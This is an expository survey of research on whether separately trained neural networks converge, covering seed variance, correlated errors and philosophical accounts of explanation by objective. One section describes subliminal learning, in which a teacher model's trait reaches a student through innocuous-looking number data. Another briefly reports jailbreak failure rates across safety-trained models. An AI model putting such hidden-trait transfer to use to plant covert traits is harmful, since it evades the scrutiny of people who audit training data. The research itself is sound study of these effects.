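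In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent and varied the architecture. When they preserved the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained the other weights, some symmetrical units appeared. They also trained a dense network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer patterns. To measure the result, they changed each weight in turn and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Some weights passed this test in networks pruned this way, but none did in networks cut to the same size by three standard methods. The result therefore depended on which connections remained as well as how many. It also depended on depth, and the best depth differed for each picture.

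Changing the training can also reduce fractured organisation. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first one's activations, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress, which is a form of regularisation. Gradient descent then produced a nearly identical butterfly, but with visibly more regular units. Fractured organisation is therefore avoidable under gradient descent.

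Some evidence suggests that such differences have practical effects. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that well-organised networks forget less when they are trained on something new. Sheppard and colleagues also applied their method to a transformer learning division modulo 97, where networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the added reward, the median network reached 99% accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. However, the reward could have sped up learning by discouraging memorisation in some other way, so the result does not establish that better-organised activations were the cause.

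## Do differences between training runs change how networks behave?

Differences in features, algorithms or geometry would matter little to someone who only uses a network's outputs if those outputs were the same. Separately trained networks often give similar outputs on inputs that resemble the training data, but their outputs differ more on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

### One hundred copies of BERT

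McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, training each one further to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs used the same data, objective and pretrained weights. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier added on top of BERT.

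On new sentence pairs of the same kind, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. Copies this accurate would have agreed on only about 72% if their mistakes had been unrelated.

The researchers then used a second test, HANS, which contains sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a copy that relies on word overlap will answer that it does. On pairs that swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Across the whole category of examples on which word overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The copies were reasonably consistent on the other five categories.

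McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different places with equally low loss. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and co-authors that supports this. The copies that used grammar and those that relied on word overlap were in separate basins, or low regions, of the loss surface.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data. They found that models trained with different seeds could have nearly equal accuracy but differ in their individual predictions and on measures of social bias.

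### Behaviour that the objective tests

A training objective constrains a behaviour only to the extent that changing the behaviour would change the loss on the training data. For the BERT copies, the objective constrained the labels of ordinary sentence pairs but barely constrained those of subject–object swaps. Similarly, next-word prediction weights each context by how often it occurs, so mispredicting a very rare name raises the loss very little.

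Behaviour that the objective does not determine can still be the same across runs. The 100 copies behaved consistently on most of HANS, although their training data contained no examples from it. Their shared data and starting weights could have produced that consistency. Only repeated training runs can show which of the behaviours left undetermined by the objective vary.

### Repeating the pretraining

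McCoy and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, but van der Wal and colleagues repeated all of pretraining to produce the PolyPythias models. They found that models of the same size reached similar accuracy across seeds, except for two of the 410-million-parameter runs, whose loss had spiked during training.

Individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 when all answers match. On two sets of science questions, kappa reached about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. If each question has four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time. Scores for gender bias also varied widely, though the researchers attribute much of that variation to unreliable benchmarks.

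Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used KL divergence to compare the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias seeds at each model size. After a short period with little change, the models rapidly became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then moved apart as they began to use context, even though every model's loss kept falling. Finally, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

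The models' predictions agreed most for frequent words and for function words such as "the". For rare words, they differed more after training than before. This fits the idea that the objective only weakly constrains predictions for rare words. Bangachev and colleagues also found lower agreement in the representations of rare words.

Sometimes one training run learns a skill that another lacks. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that added the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. Larger networks were more likely to succeed.

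They found a similar split in existing language models. They randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models and retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model never learned the answer format and scored near zero, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format.

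Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to, but all ten seeds did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, though at different points in training. The skill appeared suddenly, together with particular attention patterns. Copying those patterns into the checkpoint just before the skill appeared was enough to produce most of it.

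Scale therefore removes some differences between runs. It is less clear whether larger models vary in the same way on skills they can only just perform. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly with the seed, even when only the initial weights changed, although scores on HellaSwag and the error in predicting Wikipedia text were fairly stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average over several benchmarks varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds, but scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6. An average can hide larger changes in individual skills if some improve while others get worse.

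Some of the apparent variation between runs is also noise from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation across runs of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real.

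### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and co-authors reported that one model can pick up another's trait from data unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of numbers.
2. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
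3. Fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Cloud and co-authors found that a student model trained on number sequences from a teacher that prefers cats often names the cat as its own favourite animal. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Scientific American compares a network to pushpins joined by strings, where pulling one string towards its position in the teacher drags other parts of the student along.

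A small image classifier shows the effect more simply. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used a teacher and a student network with the same starting weights. Each had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits with the first ten outputs. The student never saw a digit and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 seeds, the student then read 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. In similar experiments, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, found that the student learned to read digits only if it shared the teacher's starting weights.

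### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and co-authors proposed an explanation based on one small training step. Let g be the gradient of the digit-reading loss at the shared starting weights, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the extra outputs.

1. The teacher takes a step of size a to reduce its digit loss. Its weights change by −a·g, so its extra outputs change by −a·Jg.
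2. The student still has the starting weights, so its extra outputs differ from the teacher's by exactly that change. A step of size b to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by −ab·JᵀJg.
3. The student's digit loss therefore changes by g · (−ab·JᵀJg) = −ab·‖Jg‖².

Because a square cannot be negative, copying the extra outputs in small steps never makes the student worse at reading digits, and it makes the student better whenever the teacher's training changed those outputs at all.

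The square appears because the teacher and student have the same J. Suppose there are two weights and one extra output, with g = (1, 2) and a = 0.1. If J is (3, 1), the teacher's extra output falls by 0.5, and the student lowers its own by moving its weights in the direction (−3, −1). If J is (−3, −1), the teacher's extra output rises by 0.5, and the student raises its own by moving its weights in the same direction, which reduces the digit loss in both cases.

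Now suppose the student has different starting weights, so that its J is (3, 1) while the teacher's is (−3, −1), with g kept the same for simplicity. The teacher's output rises, so the student moves in the direction (3, 1), which increases its digit loss. With unrelated starting weights, copying the teacher's extra outputs is not guaranteed to help with digits.

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the argument still holds over many steps. The gradients for copying and for reading digits were aligned on 78% of steps, but only very slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed the aligned part of each update, accuracy on digits fell to 10%, but the student copied the extra outputs just as well. Two students could therefore meet the copying objective equally well while only one could read digits.

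### Later replications and exceptions

Nief and colleagues questioned how general the effect is. They found it in language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The rank of these matrices limits how many directions the update can use. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or disappeared when they changed the opening instructions between training and testing.

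Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak at intermediate ranks to the learning rate. Once they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights produced transfer with far more data. The effect is therefore not specific to LoRA, but its strength depends heavily on how the student is trained.

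Another dispute concerns the shared start. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the effect requires one, because the student can trace the numbers back to the trait only if it has the same internal links between them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions. They trained students on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal, and control students on numbers from an ordinary model. They then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control did:

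| Pythia teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four rows are well above chance, so the effect does not require a shared start, though a shared start makes it much stronger. Tang and colleagues had to train new models for the third row because they discovered that the PolyPythias models released as differing only in initial weights had not used different weight seeds.

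Initial weights did not always matter most. In OLMo, another family of language models, the median gain was 2.1 points when the models shared initial weights but not training text, and 3.4 points when they shared the text but not the weights. Some of the signal may be simple enough for unrelated models to share. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that preserved only how often the teacher used each number, and in Pythia these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer within a single model.

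A skill was harder to pass between model families than within one. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher model skilled at counting letters improved a student of the same model through answers to unrelated questions, but a student from another family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a possible reason. It describes directions, extracted from a model's activation space, that push the model towards a trait. These directions helped predict trait-influenced text from the same model more reliably than text from a different one.

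These results show that two networks can respond similarly to ordinary inputs and still change differently when trained on the same new data. The objective alone does not explain this, because an objective of copying numbers or noise outputs includes nothing about animals or digits. The starting weights determine what else changes as a network learns to copy those outputs.

### Inputs that only one network treats as equivalent

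To recognise a dog, a network has to ignore some differences between inputs, such as pose and lighting. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for differences that networks ignore without needing to. They adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural image or sound, and called the result a model metamer. The activations in later layers and the network's answer then matched as well.

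Feather and colleagues generated metamers from ten vision networks and two speech networks. People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but those made from the last layers often looked like noise, and people identified them at close to chance. The network that produced them still classified them correctly. Networks trained without labels showed the same pattern. Changes to the training or architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images or sounds.

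Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. If the task had required a network to treat these inputs as equivalent, other networks trained on the task should have done so too. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has idiosyncratic invariances in addition to those the task requires. The networks differed in architecture, so the experiment does not show how much these invariances would change between seeds.

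Most similarity scores cannot reveal these differences, because researchers calculate the scores on natural images. Two networks could have a CKA of 1 on a test set of photographs and still disagree about inputs that look like noise. Such inputs are rare outside the laboratory, but the result limits how far one can generalise from a high score.

### Errors that models share

Language models also have many failures in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. To avoid counting agreement on correct answers, they looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly:

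| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. According to Kim and colleagues, concurrent work by Goel and co-authors used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

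Random errors are a low standard for comparison, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the agreement, because two accurate models would both choose the correct answer and be marked wrong. McCoy and colleagues found 526 sentence pairs that all 100 BERT copies got wrong, some of which were arguably mislabeled. Undisclosed links between models could also increase agreement. Two models on HELM from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

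Shared errors count against the idea that networks behave arbitrarily wherever they fall short of the optimum, but they do not show that the objective alone produced the errors. Next-word prediction can reward a model for repeating a common misconception, but only if the misconception is in its training text. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found both common and run-specific failures among 150 safety-trained models. The correlation between two models' patterns of failing to refuse harmful requests was 0.78 when their pretraining data and seed both differed, 0.81 when they shared only the data, and 0.98 when they came from the same pretraining run.

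## Does convergence justify explaining a network by its objective alone?

Biologists often explain a trait by what natural selection favours, without tracing how any one population acquired it. A standard example is their explanation of why many species have about as many males as females, and philosophers have used it to work out when such explanations succeed. Explaining a network by its objective is the same kind of argument, with training in place of natural selection.

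### Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio

If a generation of 40 males and 60 females has 120 offspring, the males average three offspring each and the females two, because every offspring has one father and one mother. Parents who had mostly sons therefore end up with more grandchildren. If their descendants inherit the tendency to have sons, males become more common, and the advantage shrinks until there are equal numbers of each sex. When males outnumber females, the same process favours daughters.

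Sober, in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, traces the mathematics to Carl Düsing, who in 1884 argued that the sexes become equally numerous by the age at which they reproduce. In 1930 R. A. Fisher added the cost of raising offspring, and his argument predicts the ratio at an earlier point, when parental care ends. If m and f are the numbers of males and females at that point, and c_m and c_f are the average costs of raising one of each, the population settles where

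m · c_m = f · c_f

If a daughter costs twice as much to raise as a son, there will be twice as many sons.

Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) used Fisher's argument to describe a distinct kind of explanation. An equilibrium explanation shows that a population would have reached the same sex ratio from many starting points and by many routes. It leaves out the population's causal history, including its original sex ratio and every drought and epidemic that changed that ratio.

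Philosophers disagree about how complete such an explanation is. In *Moving Beyond Causes*, Rice (2013) discusses Michael Strevens's example of a ball that rolls to the bottom of a basin. Strevens argues that the equilibrium explanation describes the ball's path, though vaguely, by placing its start somewhere on the rim. He thinks models that leave out the underlying mechanism explain less deeply than models that include it. Rice replies that adding the actual path would make the explanation apply to fewer cases, and that learning that the path made no difference is informative.

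Rice also argues that showing an outcome is the best available explains it only if there is also reason to expect the system to reach it, a requirement that matters for networks. G. A. Parker's study of dung flies illustrates this. A male that mates for longer fertilises more eggs, with diminishing returns, but has less time to look for other females. Searching and guarding took 156 minutes on average, and Parker calculated that a male would fertilise eggs at the highest rate by mating for 41 minutes. The observed average was 36 minutes. The calculation explains that figure only if we also assume that selection outweighed chance and genetic limits.

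### The case for explaining networks this way

The argument for networks has the same form. Training runs begin from different random weights and differ in architecture and data order, but they end with similar representations because those representations achieve a low loss. It would then matter little which run produced a given network or which weights it ended with, just as it matters little which droughts a population went through. Studies of convergence provide evidence that many different training runs produce similar representations.

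In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that leaving out details can be part of what makes a model explanatory. Besides Fisher's model, they discuss a highly simplified model of fluid flow. Fluids made of different molecules flow in the same large-scale patterns, and the model reproduces those patterns with almost none of the molecular detail. Batterman and Rice argue that the model explains the patterns because there is a separate account of why the molecular differences are irrelevant.

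Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that this account cannot show why the model explains the fluid but not vice versa. He also argues that it may amount to the view it rejects, that a model explains a system by sharing features with it.

Lange's point about asymmetry also applies to similarity scores. If networks A and B have the same geometry, neither network's geometry explains the other's. An explanation also requires an argument for why the differences between A and B had no effect on their geometry. The theorems about optimal solutions and about noise in training are attempts at such an argument, though each depends on restrictive assumptions.

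Cao and Yamins hold that people understand a system when they know how its behaviour depends on the factors that cause it, an idea they later called functional intelligibility. Those factors can include the task the system had to master and the limits under which it developed, as well as its parts. Someone who knows how a different task would have changed a network could therefore understand it even if nobody can read its weights. They expect hard tasks to be especially informative because, under the contravariance principle, harder tasks leave fewer solutions.

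They present this as one of two kinds of explanation and discuss mechanisms in a companion paper. Similarly, *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* points out that people who think deep networks explain vision can accept that the explanation is incomplete. These philosophers don't defend the stronger claim that a network's objective is enough by itself to explain the network.

### Predicting errors from the training task

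The best-known success of this approach concerns the errors of language models. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the problem these models learn to solve, predicting the next word of internet text. They reasoned that accuracy should depend on how common the task is and on how probable the input and the correct answer are as text. They expected this even for tasks whose correct answer has nothing to do with probability.

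"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was to decode a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A short program can do this perfectly for any message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable. It also did much better with a shift of 13, which is common on internet forums, than with rarer shifts.

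In a 2024 follow-up, the same researchers tested o1, which OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. This fits the idea that changing the objective changes the errors, although o1 also differed from earlier models in other ways, including how much text it produced before answering.

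*Embers of Autoregression* shows that we can learn something useful about a network from its training task without examining its mechanism. But its predictions were about outputs, so they required no claim about internal structure and no evidence of convergence. They also relied on the training data, because the formula for next-word prediction doesn't specify which ciphers are popular online. A model trained to fill in missing words in the same text might well show a similar preference for probable answers. The study therefore supports explaining behaviour by the objective and data together more than by the objective alone.

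### Three conditions for the inference

Evidence that networks are alike must meet three conditions to show that their objective explains the similarity. The explanation of the sex ratio illustrates each condition.

| Condition | In the sex-ratio case | In networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the structure changes when the objective changes | where siblings mate with each other, selection favours more daughters | replace only the objective and compare the results |
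| Robustness: the structure stays the same when the recipe changes | selection favours equal numbers under monogamy and polygamy | vary the architecture, optimiser and seed |
| Matched grain: the explanation covers only the detail that was found to agree | the argument predicts the ratio in the population, not in each family | explain broad categories if only those match |

The example of sensitivity is a parasitic wasp that W. D. Hamilton considered in 1967, whose young mate with each other inside the host where they hatch. If one mother lays all the eggs in a host, extra sons only compete with their brothers, so she has the most grandchildren if she produces just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. As more mothers share a host, the best sex ratio moves towards Fisher's. In all these cases selection favours having more grandchildren, and the setting determines which ratio achieves that.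 The closest parallel in networks is keeping the loss formula the same and changing the data.

Düsing's explanation of why males and females are equally common is more robust than Charles Darwin's. Darwin's relied on monogamy, but many polygamous species also have even sex ratios. Düsing's depends only on the average number of offspring per male and per female, which stays the same even if a few males father most of the young.

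The sex-ratio argument also explains the ratio only at the level of the population. Once the population reaches equilibrium, a mother of five sons does as well on average as a mother of five daughters, so selection no longer favours any particular mix within a family.

Networks only partly meet the sensitivity condition. When Li, Vu and colleagues gave two networks different labels for the same images, the networks became less alike. But Chen and Bonner found components that appeared in networks trained on nine different tasks, and no single task can explain what all nine produced. Agreement between networks with different objectives therefore counts against explanation by objective, unless those objectives are versions of a single objective. In distillation experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, student networks learned different embeddings from loss formulas with the same optimum, so their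 structure was sensitive to the objective in ways that the shared optimum can't explain.

The evidence for robust convergence varies with the kind of structure. Features in a transformer matched those in a Mamba model almost as well as they matched those in a second transformer. But in networks trained on modular addition, placing two embeddings side by side instead of adding them changed the first layer's geometry from a disc to a torus. In theory, the optimiser also matters, since a bias toward small weights can lead to different representations than a bias toward small gradients.

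### When a tie at one grain breaks at another

A study of vision models and brains shows why the explanation has to be at the same level of detail as the evidence. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people who had watched over a thousand three-second videos. The best-scoring models included CLIP, V-JEPA 2 (which learns by predicting missing parts of videos) and VGGT (which estimates the three-dimensional layout of a scene), and these three differ in objective, data and architecture.

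For most brain regions, several models effectively tied with the best one, meaning their average scores fell within its 95% confidence interval. When the researchers scored models by linear prediction, the benchmark was nearly saturated, because the best models matched or exceeded the agreement between one person's brain and another's. Someone who looked only at these scores might conclude that very different training had led to the same result.

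The researchers then applied a stricter test. Each region in one person's brain resembles some regions of another person's brain more than others, and this pattern is very stable across people. A model layer that matches a region should have the same pattern. For example, if a region strongly resembles early visual areas but only weakly resembles motion-processing areas, so should the layer. Even top-ranked models often failed this test, and models that had tied on the ordinary score differed sharply on it.

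Höfling and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores may be enough to identify a useful tool for predicting brain activity, but that a claim of similar computation needs stronger evidence. Their results compare models with brains, and a tie based on ten people may only mean that the test could not separate the models, but the same caution applies to comparisons between networks. The agreement between vision and language models is clearest for broad neighbourhoods of items, so explaining that agreement does not explain exactly how items are arranged within those neighbourhoods.

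### Causes other than the objective

Critics object that the networks could be alike because of something they share other than their objective. A 1710 argument by John Arbuthnot had a similar gap. He reported that London's christening records listed more boys than girls in each of 82 years. If boys and girls were equally likely, the probability of this would be below one in 2⁸², so he concluded that the pattern was the work of God. Nicholas Bernoulli replied that Arbuthnot had considered only equal odds, and that a long run of years with more boys would be unsurprising if each birth had an 18/35 probability of being a boy.

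Sober concludes more generally that evidence can favour one hypothesis over another without settling how either compares with a third. A high calibrated similarity score is evidence against the hypothesis that two networks are unrelated. It does not favour the objective over the data, the architecture or the developers' habits as the explanation, because each could also make the networks similar.

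The essay *An Ontology of Representations* also raises the possibility that researchers notice and report the features they recognise. Edge and curve detectors are easy to spot in many networks, while a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts attracts less attention as evidence about universality. The essay also argues that edge detectors are a special case because they are close to the mathematically best way to encode small image patches. This supports explaining at least early visual features by optimisation. The essay finds much less evidence that networks converge on detectors for dogs or trees.

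Defenders can reply that an objective always applies to some data, so the objective is still a cause even if the data is one too. They can also argue that training on enough kinds of data would cancel out the peculiarities of individual datasets. The essay takes this argument seriously but doubts that the resulting model would reflect reality itself. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures all come from instruments that people designed, and they record what people chose to measure.

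### Adaptations and by-products

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected to this style of explanation in their 1979 paper on the spandrels of San Marco. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that appear when builders set a dome on rounded arches. They are a by-product of the arches, but in St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architects had made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of dividing an organism into traits, inventing a use for each, and inventing another whenever the first one failed.

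Networks have by-products too. In experiments on subliminal learning, a student network learned to recognize digits even though it was trained only to copy unrelated outputs. The frequencies a network uses for modular addition vary with the seed, so it would be a mistake to explain them by their advantages over other frequencies. An idle unit may have no effect on the loss.

People who explain networks by their objectives can answer the charge of inventing stories afterwards better than biologists can. A biologist has to infer what selection favoured in the past, whereas a network's objective is written in its training code. Researchers can also repeat the training, or remove a component and measure the effect on the loss. Some predictions are also too specific to have been invented afterwards. Shai and colleagues, for example, calculated a fractal from the process that generated the data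 and then found it in the network.

The reply works for structures that have passed such tests. Knowing a network's objective does not show that any given component serves it. Removing a component can show that the network depends on it, but not that training had to produce it. Rice's requirement also applies, because a structure may be optimal even if training does not tend to reach it.

### Several mechanisms, and how each one works

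One function can have several mechanisms. In humans, the father's sperm determines a child's sex, while in many turtles the temperature of the nest does. Fisher's sex-ratio argument applies to both because it does not depend on the mechanism. A critic will object that, for the same reason, we cannot tell from a network's objective which mechanism it has.

One reply, suggested by Batterman and Rice's account, is that if the mechanisms all produce the same large-scale pattern, the differences between them are irrelevant to that pattern, and an explanation that leaves them out applies more widely. But a detail irrelevant to one question may be crucial to another. The internal differences between the 100 copies of BERT hardly mattered on ordinary sentence pairs, but the shared objective could not explain which copies would fail on pairs that swapped subject and object.

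A related objection is that explaining why a structure exists does not explain how it works. Hearts exist because animals need to circulate blood, but a surgeon who knew only this could not repair a valve. Likewise, someone who knew only that a language model benefits from tracking the subject of a sentence would not know which components track it, or what changing them would do.

Cao and Yamins can accept this objection, since they treat purposes and mechanisms as complementary. It counts against the claim that explanations can leave out mechanisms altogether. Knowing the purpose can guide the search for the mechanism, as it did when researchers looked for belief states in transformers. For some practical questions, such as which cipher a model will probably get wrong, knowing the purpose may be enough.

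### What similarity scores leave open about meaning

Several philosophical critiques from 2026 accept that there is convergence but question whether it shows what Huh and colleagues propose about reality.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) relies on Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a network is shown a dog, but also for the pattern of light that the dog reflects, and occasionally for a horse in poor light. Correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents dogs, a pattern of light, or "dogs or badly lit horses". If it represents the last, the response to the horse is not an error. Finding the same state in a second network doesn't settle the question, because the same question arises there.

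Similarity scores compare how networks arrange their inputs, so they cannot show what the arrangement is about. Landau and Keren think that recent work by Gröger and colleagues makes this worry a practical one, because larger models have more opportunities to agree by chance. But chance agreement is a separate, statistical problem, and removing its effect from the scores would still leave the disjunction problem unsolved.

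One philosophical response, teleosemantics, ties what a state represents to its function. On classical versions, functions come from evolutionary history. Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person created accidentally by lightning, is a difficult case for these versions because it has no evolutionary history, so its thoughts would be about nothing. Nicholas Shea's version also allows functions to arise from learning, which would let it cover trained networks.

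This reply gives the objective a further role, because training determines which responses count as successes. However, Landau and Keren stress that a state's function also depends on how later parts of the system use it, so they recommend mechanistic analysis to find out what a model represents. On this view, knowing the objective is not enough to work out what the network's states mean.

Landau and Keren acknowledge that defenders of convergence can make a more modest claim, that networks may converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data. This leaves open what reality is ultimately like. The disjunction problem also does not count against a purely causal explanation, since an objective could produce a structure regardless of what that structure represents.

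*Reality and Practice* criticises the philosophical conclusion that Huh and colleagues draw, arguing that nothing in their mathematics requires an ideal reality behind the data. They compare networks by the similarities between pairs of inputs, and their derivation ends in a statistic about which observations occur together. Both are facts about relations within the data. The paper offers an alternative based on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that board games, ball games and card games have no single feature in common, only overlapping resemblances. On this view, categories are similarly useful groupings that people maintain through what they do, and pictures and words go together because people use them together. Since practices change, the geometry that networks share would reflect the practices of one period.

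A realist can answer that the world helps determine which things occur together. *Reality and Practice* partly agrees, since it describes human practice as physically constrained. The two sides differ over whether the shared geometry would stay the same if people's practices changed.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, also accept a shared geometry and reject the Platonic interpretation. Some of the work they review shows that relations within a model can help a good deal in identifying which item is which. Schnaus and co-authors matched image categories to words without any paired examples, using only the similarities within each model, and correctly classified 51.1% of the images in a ten-class set, compared with 10% for guessing. In a simulation of early word learning by Aho and co-authors, a learner that already knew about 21 concepts chose correctly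 between two ways of pairing new words with new images about 80% of the time. These results show a match between two representations, not yet between a representation and the world.

Ramidi and Scharp list three other possible sources of the shared structure: the algorithms that produce the embeddings, the way human brains process information, and Earth's environments. The first leaves the objective some role, because an objective is part of a training algorithm. The other two would affect networks through the data that people produce, and networks with quite different objectives could inherit the same structure from that data.
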